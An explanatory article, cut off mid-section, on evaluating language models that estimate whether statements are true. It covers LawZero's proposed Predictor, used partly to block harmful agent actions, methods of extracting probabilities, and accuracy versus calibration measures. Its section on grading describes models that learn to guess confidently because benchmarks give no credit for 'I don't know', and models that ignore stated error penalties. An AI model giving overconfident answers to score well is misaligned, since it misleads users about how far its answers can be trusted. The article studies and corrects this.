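# Calibration versus accuracy in evaluating language models that estimate whether statements are true

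## What a truth-estimating language model outputs

A truth-estimating language model, or truth estimator, takes a statement and returns a probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is trying to build such a model for two main uses. The first is weighing hypotheses and forecasts, such as whether a drug will treat a disease. The second is guarding against harmful actions by AI agents. Before an agent acts, the estimator assigns a probability to "this action will cause harm", and surrounding software blocks the action if the probability is too high.

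In both uses somebody acts on the number itself, so it matters whether about one in twenty of the statements the model assigns 0.05 are true. This property, calibration, differs from accuracy, which is how often the model gives true statements more than 0.5 and false ones less. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

The input has to be a statement that can be true or false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the formal paper behind LawZero's plan, rules out "Hello!" and "Red is the best color". Adding context usually turns such a string into a statement that can be given a probability, such as "Yoshua prefers the color red over others".

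### The chance of a string and the chance of a claim

A chatbot answers the Montreal question with text, which may be something like "that's unlikely, but possible". This is useful to a reader, but a tester can hardly use it because nobody knows what probability "unlikely" stands for.

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. As LawZero points out, these probabilities measure how likely a given sequence of tokens is to complete the input, not whether a claim in the input is true.

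The probability a language model assigns to a sentence can differ from the probability that the sentence is true. One claim has many wordings, and the probability is split among them. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" answer the same question equally well, but as different strings they have different probabilities. Length also lowers a string's probability. Twenty tokens in a row at 0.5 each have a combined probability of about one in a million, whether or not the sentence is true. A false sentence, such as a popular myth, can also be very probable because people write it often.

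Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that one can only ask a normal language model whether a person would respond in a particular way. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats this limitation as a problem of indirect measurement. One can observe the model's distribution over verbal responses to a prompt, but inferring probabilities for states of the world from it requires a further step.

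### LawZero's proposed Predictor

LawZero's Scientist AI design centres on a network whose only job is to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given some context. Bengio and colleagues call this network the Predictor and write its output as Q(y | x), where y is the statement and x is the context. The Predictor keeps no memory of earlier queries, so it always treats the same query the same way.

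The training target is a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior, a set of weights over possible explanations, and shifts weight towards the explanations that made the evidence more likely. If two explanations start out level and the evidence is four times as likely under one of them, that one ends up with probability 0.8, and 0.8 is its posterior. In LawZero's scheme the explanations are causal models of the world, with more initial weight on those that have short descriptions, and the evidence is the whole training dataset. Writing P₀ for the prior and D for the data, the target for each query is

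P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

The paper requires a training objective that equals zero when Q matches this posterior on every query and is positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for such a large set of statements, so a real Predictor would only approximate it, with accuracy that depends on its computing power. It could do so in a single pass through the network or with a second component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements that bear on the query, such as a proof sketch when the query is a mathematical conjecture. Q then evaluates those statements, and the system averages over the results.

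A tester can find out whether it rained in Montreal, but cannot look up the posterior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior may be mistaken if the prior is bad or the data are limited. A Predictor could therefore match the posterior exactly and still give probabilities that differ from how often statements turn out to be true. Even epistemic caution, the paper's condition against unwarranted certainty, compares Q with the posterior, not with the facts. So even a proof that training approaches the posterior doesn't remove the need to test the outputs against statements whose truth is known.

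Much also depends on the data, because a model that learns from raw text learns what people say. LawZero addresses this with a step called contextualization, which sorts every record into one of two forms. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example that Ptolemy did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though the claim is false. The truth of the claim then becomes a latent variable, which the model never observes and has to infer. When the Predictor learns from a record of somebody asserting a claim, the design also forces it to assign a probability to the claim itself. If the internet filled up with assertions that the Earth is flat, a Predictor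 that worked as intended would learn a good deal about the people making them and could leave its estimate of the Earth's shape unchanged.

The formal paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm. Verified facts also look harder to separate from communication acts than the examples suggest. The paper counts "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, but it counts scientific theories that people have communicated as communication acts. A person or a program will have to decide a very large number of cases like that.

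LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Predictor. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the July press release for the formal paper, proposes experiments to test its assumptions but reports none. Fornasiere and colleagues say evaluation of the components is under way. The experimental study on LawZero's *Research* page addresses a different question, whether existing open models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. In September LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany to develop the system, and in November Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gave 2027 as the date for the first demonstration of working products. For now, LawZero's work provides a clear description of what a truth estimator should be, but evidence about how well truth estimators work has to come from other models.

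### Getting a probability out of an ordinary language model

Most of those other models are ordinary language models with an added procedure that turns a statement into a number. Three such procedures are common.

**The probability of "True".** The tester asks the model whether a statement is true or false and reads the probability it assigns to the answer token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this with models at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their prompt showed a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and offered (A) for True and (B) for False. They called the probability of (A) P(True). Suppose a model puts 0.72 on (A), 0.18 on (B), and the rest on other tokens. Dividing 0.72 by the two options' total of 0.90 gives p = 0.8.

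P(True) is still a next-token probability, but the model now has only two strings to choose between, each standing for one answer, so different wordings of the claim no longer compete. Calibration also depends a good deal on the prompt. The models in the study are long out of date, but the largest, with 52 billion parameters, had well-calibrated probabilities on true-or-false versions of BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. When the proposed answers were the model's own and the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True) was mostly close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding worked examples helped.

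A tester can ask the model to write down, as a percentage, how likely the statement is to be true. This works with any chatbot, including those whose makers don't expose token probabilities. But the model produces "90%" as it does any other text, and nothing in the mechanism ties that figure to the model's underlying probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues tried a related method, training a model to write its confidence that it could answer a question, in steps of ten percentage points. Early experiments showed no major gains and they moved on, though they thought the idea deserved another look. Steps of ten are also coarse for a truth estimator, because they leave no value between 90% and 100% to separate fairly sure from almost certain.

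**Agreement among repeated samples.** The tester asks the same question many times, with the randomness in the model's sampling switched on, and takes the share of answers that come back True. If 18 samples out of 20 do, p = 0.9. If the model replies with a bare True or False, this is an expensive way of estimating the token probability. It becomes more interesting when the model reasons before it answers, since different chains of reasoning can end in different places and the share averages over them. (LawZero's Explainer is a cousin of this, except that it averages probabilities where this method counts votes.)

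Sampling is noisy, though. The standard error of a share p from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.07 when p is 0.9 and n is 20. Telling 0.97 from 0.99 would take hundreds of samples per statement. A worse problem is that agreement among samples measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is true. If a popular myth is common in its training data, a model may repeat the myth in all 20 samples.

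Kadavath and colleagues also combined the methods by sampling five answers to a question, showing all five to the model, and then asking it for P(True) on one of them. On tasks with short answers, this worked clearly better than showing a single answer.

Developers can instead train a model to return a probability directly, as LawZero intends to do with its Predictor. TypeSafe's Jev is a model of this type. Kadavath and colleagues built an early, partial version by adding an output to a language model to predict whether it would answer a given question correctly. They sampled 30 answers per question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "known" and 10 labelled "unknown" to the training data, which pushes the output towards two thirds. This probability is about the model's own knowledge, so the model isn't yet a truth estimator, but the method shows how a network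 can learn to output probabilities from yes-or-no labels.

A single language model can thus give several different probabilities for the same statement. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that this is true of probabilities in general, because each is the output of some prediction method, which includes the choice of what to look at as well as the calculation that follows. For an ordinary language model, the truth estimator being tested is the model together with its prompt and the procedure for reading off the number, so changing the prompt may change the scores.

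### Ten statements and two estimators

The example below illustrates the measures using the probabilities that two imaginary truth estimators, A and B, assign to five true statements and five false ones.

| Label | Statement | In fact | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. | True | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| T2 | Canberra is the capital of Australia. | True | 0.98 | 0.90 |
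| T3 | 97 is a prime number. | True | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| T4 | Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania. | True | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| T5 | Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis than to orbit the Sun. | True | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| F1 | The Moon is larger than the Earth. | False | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| F2 | Lisbon is the capital of Spain. | False | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| F3 | 91 is a prime number. | False | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| F4 | The Danube flows into the North Sea. | False | 0.05 | 0.30 |
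| F5 | The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. | False | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The *base rate* is the share of statements in the test set that are true, here 5 in 10. It depends on which statements the test's builders include. Kadavath and colleagues paired each correct answer with one randomly chosen wrong answer, which fixes the base rate at one half. A collection of rumours would have a very different base rate.

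A probability above 0.5 counts as a *verdict* of True, and one below 0.5 as a verdict of False. *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right. A's verdicts on Venus and the Great Wall are wrong, so its accuracy is 8 out of 10. B's verdicts on those two and on Kilimanjaro are wrong, so its accuracy is 7 out of 10.

*Confidence* is the probability the estimator gives its own verdict, the larger of p and 1 − p. It runs from 0.5 to 1, and a low p can mean high confidence. A's 0.02 for the Venus statement is a verdict of False with confidence 0.98. B's 0.40 is also a verdict of False, with confidence 0.60.

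*Calibration* means that probabilities match frequencies, so that a fraction p of the statements given probability p are true. In Höltgen's illustration, about 60 of 100 events predicted with probability 0.6 should occur. He prefers a broader definition, which counts predictions as calibrated for a set of events if they add up to the number that occur. A's ten probabilities add up to 5.00, exactly the number of true statements, and B's add up to 4.75.

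A is perfect by that test over the whole set, even though it gave 0.02 to a true statement and 0.95 to a false one. Its probabilities are too low by 1.08 in total on the true statements and too high by 1.08 on the false ones, so the errors cancel. The narrower definition is meant to rule out such cancellation by requiring agreement at each level of probability. Ten statements with ten different probabilities are too few to check this properly.

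*Discrimination* is how well the scores separate true statements from false ones, or right verdicts from wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the scores. If all of B's probabilities were halved, the ranking would stay the same, so B would discriminate as well as before. But the probabilities would be poorly calibrated, adding up to less than 2.4 although five statements are true. None would reach 0.5, so every verdict would be False and accuracy would drop to 5 in 10. Conversely, an estimator that returned 0.5 for all ten statements would be calibrated on this set but would not separate true statements from false ones at all.

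Model A gets one more verdict right than model B. But A's two wrong verdicts have confidence 0.98 and 0.95, while B's three wrong verdicts have confidence no higher than 0.60. Which model estimates truth better depends on how much worse it is to be wrong at 0.98 confidence than at 0.60.

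## Why accuracy alone is a poor target

Model A scores higher than model B on accuracy, eight to seven. Accuracy is easy to compute, it doesn't require a judgment about how much harm a mistake does, and most published tests rank language models by it. But it leaves out two things that anyone acting on the outputs would want to know.

Accuracy ignores how sure the model was. If a model gives a false statement a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, its verdict is True either way, and its accuracy falls by the same amount. But a user will probably check before acting on a 0.51 and probably won't check a 0.99. Model A gave 0.02 to the true statement about Venus, and its accuracy would still be 8 out of 10 if it had given 0.49.

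Accuracy also treats an Unknown the same as a wrong answer. Suppose B returns Unknown whenever its confidence is below 0.9. It then answers four statements (water, Canberra, the Moon and Lisbon) and gets all four right. It would have gotten three of the other six right and three wrong. Counting right answers out of ten, B's score falls from 7 to 4. Whether avoiding three wrong answers is worth losing three right ones depends on what the answers are for.

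### When an answer is worth giving

Give a right answer 1 point and an Unknown 0, and take off λ points for a wrong answer. A verdict with probability c of being right then earns, on average,

c − (1 − c)λ.

A tester who wants answers only above some confidence t can choose λ so that this average is zero when c equals t. Solving t − (1 − t)λ = 0 gives λ = t/(1 − t). With that penalty the average becomes

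(c − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive when c is above t and negative when c is below it. So answering pays only when confidence exceeds t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9. A verdict with a 0.95 chance of being right is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5 on average, and one with a 0.8 chance is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. At exactly 0.9 it makes no difference, and in the examples here the model answers.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow assigned a penalty to rejection as early as 1957, in a paper on character recognition, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to trade errors against rejected inputs. In the usual statement of Chow's rule, an error has a penalty of 1, a rejection has a smaller penalty d, and the system rejects when the chance of error is greater than d. The points above follow the same scheme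 with d = 1 − t, so t = 0.9 means that one error is as bad as ten Unknowns, relative to a right answer. For a choice between two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in terms of p. With d = 0.1, the verdict is True when p is above 0.9, False when it is below 0.1, and Unknown in between.

Here are the scores of A and B at several values of t, if each model answers whenever its confidence is at least t.

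| t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −10 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 2 | 0 |

With no penalty, the scores are the counts of right answers, and A scores higher. B takes the lead just above t = 0.6, where it stops giving its last wrong verdicts. At t = 0.9, A still answers all ten statements, because its lowest confidence is 0.95, and it scores 8 − 18 = −10. B answers four and scores +4. A leads again at t = 0.99, where it answers only the two statements it is most confident about, both correctly, and B answers none. A single error there would have taken 99 points off A's score, so that row is weak evidence that A is better. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized.

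The first two rows also show that on a true-or-false test, a penalty of 1 or less never makes Unknown the better choice, because confidence in a verdict can't fall below 0.5. A penalty of 1 does discourage guessing somebody's birthday, since a guess has about one chance in 365 of being right.

Chow's rule is only as good as the probabilities it uses. A followed the rule exactly at t = 0.9 and scored −10 on these statements, but would have averaged +7 if its confidence figures had been correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, found that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes a similar point about a rescaled version of the points, in which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an Unknown still gets 0. This scoring encourages a model to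 answer only when its confidence is high enough, but doesn't provide the model's actual chance of being right.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The best-known argument against accuracy as a target is that it encourages models to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives zero for both blank and wrong answers. The student guesses because guessing can only help. They argue that the errors originate in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate text, and that confident falsehoods survive the later training meant to remove them because of how models are graded. Georgia Tech announced that a version of the paper was forthcoming in *Nature* as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, which is also the title of the announcement.

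Suppose a grader gives every response either 1 or 0, and always gives 0 to "I don't know". Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one answer has a better than zero chance of earning the point, so "I don't know" is never the best choice. A model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses. B, for example, scores 4 points if it withholds its doubtful verdicts and 7 if it gives them.

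Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. They therefore doubt that adding another hallucination test would help much, since a developer gains little from a model that does well on that test but drops a few places on the other nine.

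OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it made nearly three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a penalty of only about 0.04 points per error is enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

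A larger comparison, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company put 6,000 difficult factual questions to 36 models, told them to answer only if confident, and gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy but the highest score, because it made fewer errors. It answered about 31% of all the questions wrongly, compared with about 49% for GPT-5 (calculated from the published rates).

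Neither comparison shows that the grading caused the guessing, since these models differ in many other ways. To test that, one can train the same model under different penalties, as Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) did in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A right solution earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and the penalty for a wrong solution varied from copy to copy.

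The copy trained without a penalty learned to answer almost every puzzle and was wrong about 15% of the time. With a penalty of 1, the model declined about 60% of the harder puzzles and only 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell below 2%. A penalty of 20 was too high, and that copy declined everything. When the researchers scored every copy under every penalty, the ranking reversed much as it does for A and B. The copy trained without a penalty scored 0.837 points per puzzle when errors had no penalty and −2.36 when the penalty was 20. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559 under that harshest penalty. These are toy puzzles and a very small model, but the result directly supports the incentive argument.

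### Stating the target in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks and adding a sentence to each question. The model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than t confident, and informed that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. They suggest t = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) When t is 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

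The American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have already used penalties for wrong answers. What is new is stating the threshold t in the question, and doing so in the main benchmarks, where developers compete. A model that isn't told the penalty has to settle on one level of caution, which can't suit every penalty. When the question states the penalty, a single model could in principle be the best at every t, and the grading is fair even if the testers picked t arbitrarily. The paper calls this ability to adapt answers to the stated threshold behavioural calibration.

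In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects to the proposal and expects that users would go elsewhere if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. Xing adds that working out how sure a model is takes more computing than guessing, and that business incentives favour fast, confident answers.

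This objection seems right about chatbots, but it applies more to a high t than to the scoring. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, said in a talk published by FAR.AI as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the target could change with the context, so a trivia app and a medical service needn't use the same one. Unlike a chatbot, a truth estimator can also report 0.7 and leave the decision to whoever is asking. The amount of computation matters for methods that sample dozens of answers, but much less for a model that returns its probability in a single pass.

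Models have mostly ignored the stated penalty for mistakes. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a mistake. Whatever the penalty, the models typically declined to answer less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same with penalties from 0.1 to 100, and also asked the models how confident they were. The penalty hardly affected the models' stated confidence, which is appropriate, but it also hardly affected whether they answered, which it should have. Explicitly telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

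The researchers then applied the threshold rule to the models' stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised the scores of all ten models in the main comparison when penalties were 10 or more. GPT-5-nano went from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' confidence contained useful information that the models weren't using. That's fair, but much of the stated confidence was still too high. All ten scores remained below zero, the score a program would get by always answering "I don't know."

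A later paper, *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), found more encouraging results for announced payoffs. It offered models +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", asked them for a confidence figure, and added some general principles about honesty. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini went from answering 97% to answering 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. When the researchers then made it guess at the questions it had declined, they found that it had declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. But these payoffs make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of 0.7, and the model was right on about 64% of the questions it chose to answer.

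Training can teach a model to respond to a stated target. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put the target and its penalty into the training questions, but the resulting model still behaved much the same at every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a training step that rescaled the rewards, which usually cancelled out the size of the penalty. With that step changed, a single model declined about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

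A tester can still score a truth estimator at any t. The estimator returns p for each statement with or without a stated penalty, and the tester can apply the threshold afterwards, as in the table for A and B. One run of the test is enough for every value of t. The evidence above is a reason to prefer this to asking a model to apply the threshold itself.

Kalai and colleagues concede that scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" treats a slightly wrong date the same as dangerous medical advice. Ideally, they would base the penalty for an error on the real-world harm it causes, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

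### The case for accuracy

Calibration should not replace accuracy, however. A model that ignores the statement and always reports the base rate, like the estimator that returned 0.5 for all ten statements, is perfectly calibrated but useless. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test made of four-choice questions, uses an equivalent model as its baseline, one that picks answers at random and always reports 25% confidence. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that a language model that gave every possible string the same probability would pass their test of calibration, even though it had learned nothing about the language.

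Accuracy exposes the base-rate predictor on a balanced set, where its verdicts are no better than coin tosses. The penalised score is less reliable here, because at t = 0.9 the predictor answers nothing and gets 0, which is higher than A's −10. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own index, on which a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36. They reply that this is rare in practice, and the model that declined most often in their tests still attempted 42% of the questions. The ranking is also arguably correct under that index's penalty for wrong answers, since the 33 models below fourth place gave more wrong answers than right ones. Still, a model that always says it doesn't know is useless, so the results need to include the number of right answers.

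When a test set is lopsided, a model can do well on both measures without distinguishing true statements from false ones. If 95 out of 100 statements are true, a model that always reports 0.95 has an accuracy of 95%. At t = 0.9 it also scores 95 − 5 × 9 = +50.

For some decisions, Unknown isn't an option. Software that screens an AI agent's actions has to allow or block each one, and doing nothing has the same effect as one of the two. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5 and accuracy is the right measure. Usually one mistake is worse than the other. If allowing a harmful action is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the software should block any action whose probability of harm is above 0.05. Its probability estimates then need to be reliable around 0.05, and accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is little evidence of that.

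Sometimes errors do little harm. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch note for the benchmark, remarks that an attempt is useful in coding even if it might fail, but making up a fact is inexcusable. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works. When an answer is very easy to check, the penalty for getting it wrong should be close to zero, and then the model with the most right answers ranks first.

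Knowing more helps under any scoring. In the current results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so the two rankings that disagreed in 2025 now agree at the top. But the gap between those figures means it answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, the same answers would score about −29 per hundred questions, well below the zero it would get for declining every question. The company's instructions didn't include such a penalty, and the model might have declined more questions if they had.

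### Scoring without a fixed cost

The strongest practical argument for accuracy is probably that nobody knows what should replace the 9. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, accept that how bad it is to withhold an answer varies between applications, users and even inputs. Picking one value is risky because a system can do well at that value and badly at another. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a test treats estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 the same, though the difference matters a great deal to somebody whose threshold is 0.9.

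They reply that a good measure should hold across many penalties, so they average over all of them. They set the penalty for an error at 1 and vary the penalty for answering Unknown from 0 to 0.5, because above 0.5 a true-or-false verdict is always better than Unknown. At each setting, the system applies Chow's rule to its own confidence to decide whether to give a verdict or answer Unknown, and incurs any resulting penalty. The average of these penalties is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to the statement.

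They scale the result so that an uninformative model, which always answers 0.5, scores exactly 1, and lower scores are better. If every cost in the range has equal weight, B scores 0.49 and A scores 0.75. B is therefore best overall, despite losing at both ends of the earlier table, and the base-rate predictor comes last, as it should.

The averaging replaces the choice of penalties with a choice of how much weight to give each possible set of penalties. For uses in which accepting a wrong answer would be serious, Estienne and colleagues recommend a version that puts more weight on the cases where an Unknown carries a much smaller penalty than an error. With that version, B scores 0.56, almost the same as before, and A scores 1.16, which is worse than the model that assigns 0.5 to every statement.

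## Measuring calibration

A tester can rank two estimators by averaging many penalties, but a user who sees a probability of 0.8 wants to know what fraction of the statements given that probability are true. The tester needs a batch of these statements to measure this, because a single statement is either true or false.

Suppose an estimator assigns a probability of 0.8 to 50 statements, of which 35 are true, and 0.2 to another 50, of which 10 are true. The estimator is calibrated at 0.2, since 20% of those statements are true, but overconfident at 0.8, where only 70% are true.

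### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Real estimators return many different values, so the tester groups the statements into bins by estimated probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. A *reliability diagram* plots the share of statements in each bin that are true against the bin's mean estimated probability, with one point per bin. A calibrated estimator's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. The 50 statements at 0.8 give a point at (0.8, 0.7), which is below the diagonal because the estimated probability is too high.

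The practice of comparing forecast probabilities with observed frequencies comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated this comparison for 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecast probability was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When it was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts carried information, but Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the probability scale.

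*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It takes the gap between the two figures in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more. If bin k holds nₖ of the N statements, with mean probability pₖ and a share fₖ that are true, then

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |fₖ − pₖ|.

For the hundred statements this is 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.2| = 0.05. The probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by five percentage points on average.

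### Calibrated about what?

Most published ECE figures for language models measure the calibration of the model's confidence in its verdict, whereas the calculation above uses the probability that the statement is true. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) uses the typical method of sorting answers into 15 bins by confidence, then comparing mean confidence with accuracy in each bin.

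An estimator can have calibrated confidence but miscalibrated probabilities of truth. Suppose 35 of the 50 statements at 0.8 are true, as before, but only 5 of the 50 at 0.2 are. Verdicts of True are then right 70% of the time and verdicts of False 90% of the time. Every verdict has confidence 0.8, and 80 of the 100 are right, so the ECE for confidence is zero. But the probabilities of truth are 0.1 too high at both levels, so the ECE for truth is 0.1. If the statements were claims that an agent's actions are harmful, software that used p to decide which actions to block would overestimate the chance of harm at both levels.

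In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) proved for a broad family of error measures that the calibration error in a model's confidence never exceeds the calibration error in its full set of probabilities. The probability of truth is therefore the better thing to test in a truth estimator, and a tester who reports only the error in confidence may miss a systematic lean towards True or False.

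ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends adding a signed measure, such as mean confidence minus accuracy. In the ten-statement example, this is 0.97 − 0.80 = +0.17 for A and 0.775 − 0.70 = +0.075 for B, so both models are overconfident, and A is more overconfident than B.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss don't require bins, because they score each statement separately. Let p be the estimator's probability that a statement is true, and let y be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)². *Log loss* is the average of −ln(r), where r is the probability the estimator gave to the right answer, which is p for a true statement and 1 − p for a false one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

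| Probability given to the right answer | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 3.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

A wrong verdict at 0.98 confidence gets 2.7 times the penalty of one at 0.60 under the Brier score, and 4.3 times under log loss. On the ten statements, A has a Brier score of 0.187 and a log loss of about 0.71, while B has a Brier score of 0.122 and a log loss of about 0.37. B does better on both, although it has one more wrong verdict. A's two wrong verdicts account for more than 99% of its Brier score and 97% of its log loss.

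The two rules do differ on how bad A is. An estimator that always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69. A is better than that by the Brier score and slightly worse by log loss. The squared error for a statement can't exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit, so a single true statement with p = 0 makes the average infinite. Chidambaram and Ge ran into this with two methods of adjusting an image classifier's probabilities, both of which sometimes gave the right answer a probability of zero. Whether an infinite penalty is reasonable depends on the use, but a probability of 0 implies that no evidence could change the estimate.

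(Published Brier scores come on two scales. Brier added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, here both True and False, which doubles the figure and makes the worst score 2. The medical paper above still does this.)

Both are *proper scoring rules*, so honest reporting pays. Suppose an estimator holds that a statement is true with probability q and reports p. Its expected squared error is

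q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The estimator's report, p, affects only the first term, which is smallest when p = q. With q = 0.7, the expected error is 0.21 if the estimator reports 0.7, 0.30 if it exaggerates to 1, and 0.25 if it retreats to 0.5. The expected log loss is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, and the loss rises on either side.

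Some sensible-looking scores lack this property, such as the absolute distance |p − y|. With q = 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.42, but a report of 1 has an average penalty of only 0.30. Training an estimator on that score would therefore push it to report probabilities that are too extreme. Brier wanted a rule that gave forecasters no reason to game the score, and remarked that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

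*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) explains proper scoring rules through decisions. Each kind of mistake has a fixed penalty, someone chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty according to p, and the estimator's score is the penalty that action actually incurs. A score built this way is always a proper scoring rule. Accuracy is one too, but only weakly, because an honest report does no better than any other on the same side of 0.5. The Brier score and log loss are *strictly* proper, because an honest report does better on average than any other. The Brier score is also the measure that Estienne and colleagues get by weighting every penalty equally. Dividing the Brier scores of A (0.187) and B (0.122) by 0.25 gives the 0.75 and 0.49 in the previous section.

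### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score of 0.19 could come from bad calibration or from an estimator's failure to distinguish true statements from false ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into parts that measure these causes separately.

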